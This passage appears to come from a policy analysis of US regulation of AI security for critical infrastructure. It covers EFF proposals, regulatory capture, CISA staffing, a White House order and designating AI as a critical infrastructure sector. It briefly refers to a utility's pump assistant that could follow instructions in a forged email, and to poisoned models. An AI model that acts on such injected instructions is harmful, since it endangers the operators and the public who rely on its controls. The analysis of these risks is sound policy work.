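The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, bases its position on this point. Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) argue in *EFF to Lawmakers* that new legislation should address the risks that recent incidents have demonstrated and close gaps in existing law that let AI companies take unreasonable risks with the public's security. They argue that long-standing practices, such as monitoring and stronger sandboxing (confining a program to an isolated environment), could have prevented or limited the harm. McKinney and Python (2026) add in *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* that developers monitored their tests so poorly that they did not detect most of the incidents until long afterwards.

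EFF writes about developers that test powerful models, but its approach also applies to a water utility. Engineers knew long before language models that a program should have its own account, the fewest permissions it needs and a log of what it does. A law requiring these would remove the worst faults of the weak pump assistant and not become outdated when the next model is released.

A law limited to older security practices would not cover the newer designs that keep untrusted text away from a model's tools. These designs date mostly from 2025, and researchers are still finding out how much each one reduces a model's usefulness. The American Fintech Council's *Joint Trade Association Letter on AI-Driven Cybersecurity Risk* asks for a framework tailored to AI, including the secure deployment of agents. That request is compatible with putting the older practices into law if the law also refers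 to a separate standard, revised every year or two, for the newer designs.

Some of the industry also wants government to move quickly. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026 after four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration, some of them on baseline security. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says every user of business software needs stronger defences, ideally within months. New regulation rarely arrives that fast, so government has to rely on guidance and grants for the first year.

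### Whether rules slow adoption or help foreign rivals

Critics who worry about competition expect regulation to delay operators' adoption of useful products, including products that defend them, and to let foreign developers without the same costs catch up. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute on a Senate proposal, warns that a patchwork of rules is costly, confusing and "self-defeating". If ten states each required their own $200,000 audit of the pump assistant, the integrator would pay $2 million for audits that showed roughly the same thing.

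Londono objects to conflicting rules. The same commentary says that a single federal framework could benefit consumers and industry if it overrides state law. But states would then lose any rules stricter than the federal ones.

FedRAMP is better evidence of delay, because new cloud providers used to wait years for approval. But much of that delay came from its procedures, and its final review became far quicker once it cleared its backlog.

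Strict rules have not stopped adoption altogether. The security chiefs on Clinton's panel all come from companies that use AI widely, and some of those companies are in sectors with binding security rules, such as defence, finance and energy. But because the panel includes only adopters, it cannot show whether other companies gave up or whether these would have moved faster without the rules. A state could test how rules affect adoption by introducing a baseline in some districts a year before others and comparing how many utilities buy an assistant.

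A sensible rule need not cost much. In the earlier example, a shared product audit and a local check add $6,000 to a utility's first-year bill, or 10% for an assistant that costs $60,000 a year. That would deter a utility that expected almost no benefit from the product, but probably not one with a good use for it.

The usual examples about foreign rivals involve a different kind of restriction. In *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, for the Council on Foreign Relations, Ferren argues that recent limits on advanced models are undermining American cybersecurity and that the government needs a strategy to keep its allies' trust. AEI's *Is AI Moving Too Quickly for Cybersecurity?* cites a security team that had to use a Chinese open model to analyse an attack, but the obstacle was an American company's own safeguard, not a regulation.

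Both examples are good reasons not to cut defenders off from capable models, but they have little bearing on a rule about what a pump assistant may control. Such a rule can apply to every product sold to a utility, whoever made the model inside it, as the EU's product laws do. A Chinese developer would then gain no advantage in the American market, though it might in countries without a baseline if the American product cost more and buyers there could not see why.

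### When large developers gain from rules

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage. In November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation for the leading AI developers. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. It might also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

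Sacks's suspicion has a sound economic basis. Suppose a rule costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales and 20% for one with $100 million. If the smaller company leaves the market, the larger one gains overall if its profit from the extra customers exceeds $20 million a year. The larger company could therefore support the rule even if the rule did nothing for security.

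Whether this happens depends on how lawmakers write the rule:

| Feature | Favours large developers | Reduces the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Everyone pays for the same audit | Cost depends on size, or the state pays for small firms |
| Coverage | Small rivals have the same duties | Duties begin above a threshold of size or risk |
| Authorship | Large companies draft the standard | A public body decides, with outside experts |
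| Existing products | Models already on sale escape the tests | Old and new models take the same tests |

Amodei's plan does fairly well on coverage, because it is aimed at the leading developers and would mostly leave small integrators alone. Legislators can write such a limit into a bill, and measures in New York and Massachusetts apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The waiting period would also slow Anthropic itself. The power to block training is more worrying, because it could protect companies that already have a powerful model from challengers still trying to build one. Sacks's charge is therefore plausible for a new company trying to catch up with the leading developers, but much less so for a small integrator.

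For the pump assistant, the cost of an audit could keep newcomers out of the market. A $200,000 audit adds $1,000 per customer for an integrator with 200 customers, but $40,000 per customer, or two thirds of the product's yearly price, for a newcomer with five. A state that wants competition could pay for a newcomer's first audit. Exempting the newcomer would be cheaper, but would leave its five utilities with an unaudited product.

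Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, shares this distrust of large companies but draws a different conclusion. With Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations, it wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September asking that government, "not AI companies", set binding standards and that independent auditors check the models. The groups also want states to remain free to go further than Congress, which would bring back some of the patchwork that Londono fears.

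Leaving matters to industry doesn't prevent capture either. CISA planned firmer commitments for its voluntary pledge until executives pushed back, and the assessment firms in the GCC High case were working for Microsoft. If standards follow practice, as Tews proposes, the most experienced companies will have the most influence over them. Tews recognizes this danger and wants government to ensure that these companies "are not the only ones allowed to compete". Tech Policy Press' *What AI Policy Can Learn From Cyber* goes further and argues that waiting a decade for federal agreement would preserve "incumbency and inequity".

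The risk of capture is a good reason to examine who drafts a rule and who pays for the audit, but it is not a reason to have no rule. A public body can still be captured, particularly if it has no experts of its own and must ask the companies it regulates how their products work.

### Whether the government has enough staff

CISA would be the natural agency for much of this work, but the Trump administration cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The agency had also gone without a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office, and the White House proposed cutting its budget by a further $700 million. According to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, said in May that CISA lacked "the bench strength"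 to help plan the response to AI threats.

CISA also has no visible place in the administration's main group on AI security. Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October 2026 to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported on 2 November that public discussions of the group had left CISA out. Experts told Geller that this could make it harder for the group to work with operators. CISA may have a role that has not been made public, but operators need to know which agency to contact.

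On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage operators to describe attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). CISA already runs the government's sharing service under the 2015 act and will receive mandatory reports under CIRCIA. If the task force designs a third arrangement without CISA, it could easily duplicate the agency's work.

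CISA has begun to recover. Cybersecurity Dive reported a hiring initiative to refill its ranks and plans for working groups on subjects such as OT security. But new staff will need time to learn the work, and restoring the old headcount may not be enough, because some experts had questioned the agency's effectiveness, according to Axios.

The staff shortage affects rewards as well as mandates. FedRAMP had too few people to check a certificate properly, and a grant programme needs people to check whether the money led to a safer product. NTIA's *Cybersecurity and Privacy Accountability Mechanisms*, part of an earlier federal report on AI policy, recommended that any federal regulator of AI have capacity like CISA's and advised against relying entirely on voluntary practices.

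Good inspection design can reduce the number of people needed. Suppose 10,000 utilities use assistants from 20 integrators, and an inspector can visit 40 utilities a year. Visiting every utility annually would take 250 inspectors. Auditing the 20 products and visiting a random 5% of the utilities would take 18 people, with five specialists each auditing four products a year and 13 inspectors making the visits.

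With so few visits, fines would have to be very large to deter violations, unless automatic reports of each assistant's permissions caught most of them. Even then, the regulator would have to find and keep 18 people who understand language models.

Of the four objections, limited capacity most weakens the case for an ambitious programme in the United States today, and it is also the one Congress can most directly fix. Until Congress does, the safer choices are tools that need few federal staff, such as clear liability rules and product audits that many utilities can share. Cilluffo and Sellers (2026), in *The president has called for AI leadership. Here’s the mission*, call for clear accountability within the federal government, which would cost little and would at least stop agencies from leaving the work to each other.

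### What the White House offers operators

Existing federal help comes mostly from the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, five days after Tews's article appeared. S&P Global reports that the order set up a central channel for infrastructure operators, the government and leading AI companies to communicate, so they can patch flaws before attackers use them. The coordination group Gold Eagle grew out of this. The order also directed federal agencies to help operators, including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get AI tools for defence.

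The order also calls for a classified method of deciding which "covered frontier models" have significant cyber abilities. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security policy, lists the deadline as 1 August. The Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency share responsibility for the tests. The tests measure what a model could do to other people's systems, so a utility would learn little from them about whether its own assistant follows instructions in a forged email.

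*AI Has Changed the Critical Infrastructure Threat Equation* (Orton, 2026) describes the collaboration under the order as voluntary. A water utility can report a flaw through the channel, accept a defensive tool, or do neither. If it accepts the tool, it may find faults in its ordinary software sooner. But nobody has to remove the pump assistant's shared account or tell the utility about it.

In *Rapid Reaction*, a set of comments from the Institute for Security and Technology, Nicholas Leiserson calls the order "simultaneously necessary, insufficient, and misguided in its use of the interagency". Leiserson supports the order's attention to the rush of newly discovered flaws but objects to the Treasury running the clearinghouse, because neither AI nor cybersecurity is one of its core skills. Another comment welcomes the priority given to grants but says government still needs to "realign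 incentives".

In late November, the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) announced a coordinated effort that includes modernising federal systems. An announcement can direct attention and federal resources, but only legislation, regulators or contracts can create legal duties for integrators or private operators.

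### Whether to designate AI as critical infrastructure

A more far-reaching proposal would treat AI itself as critical infrastructure. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* (August 2026) recommends that the president make it the 17th sector. The sector would include companies that develop and run AI models, along with their data centres and specialised chips. It would get a lead federal agency, security standards, threat intelligence and a place in the national risk plan. Its companies would have to report incidents under CIRCIA. The group also wants Congress to direct CISA to audit data centres and develop enforceable standards with the companies.

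CISA has four tests for a new sector, and the proposal is open to dispute on each:

| Test | Case for designation | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| Its members share a common function | They all build, run or supply AI systems | The definition takes in chips, communications links and some power equipment that other sectors may already cover |
| Its disruption would be debilitating | A flaw in one model could spread to every product built on it | The harm depends on whether operators can manage without the model |
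| Existing frameworks are inadequate | No authority covers data poisoning or stolen models on this scale | The IT sector could take in the main developers |
| Coordination would help | Companies cannot defend against foreign states alone | CISA has newer and quicker ways to bring companies together |

The Biden administration declined to give space systems and the bioeconomy the same status when it revised the list in 2024. Officials said that space was already too much a part of other sectors to stand alone, and that the bioeconomy's risks were not distinctive enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that AI has distinctive risks and no existing regulator able to handle them. This answers the bioeconomy objection well but the space objection less well, because the proposal's central argument is that AI is interwoven with every other sector.

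CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* describes the practical difficulties. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expects agencies to fight over who leads, as they did over space. He also points to ANCHOR-CI, a programme from July 2026 that lets CISA quickly call meetings about a new threat and lets its director add individual companies to existing sectors. Bob Kolasky, a co-author of the Carnegie paper, warns that the 16 existing sectors are "all over the place" in how well they work. Both still expect critical infrastructure policy to cover leading AI companies eventually, in a new sector or an existing one.

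Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the proposal, wants CISA to lead because it already manages eight sectors and can work across the whole government. That is a fair reason in principle, but her plan would give a ninth sector to an agency that has just lost a third of its staff.

Designation would help most with the developer's part of the pump assistant. A developer that had to report a poisoned model could warn thousands of operators at once, and federal intelligence could help it protect the model from theft. Designation would do much less about the integrator's decision to let a model that reads email also control pumps, because it does not itself set product rules. Adding the largest developers to the IT sector through ANCHOR-CI would bring some of the same coordination sooner, and would show whether CISA can handle the extra work before the president creates a new sector.
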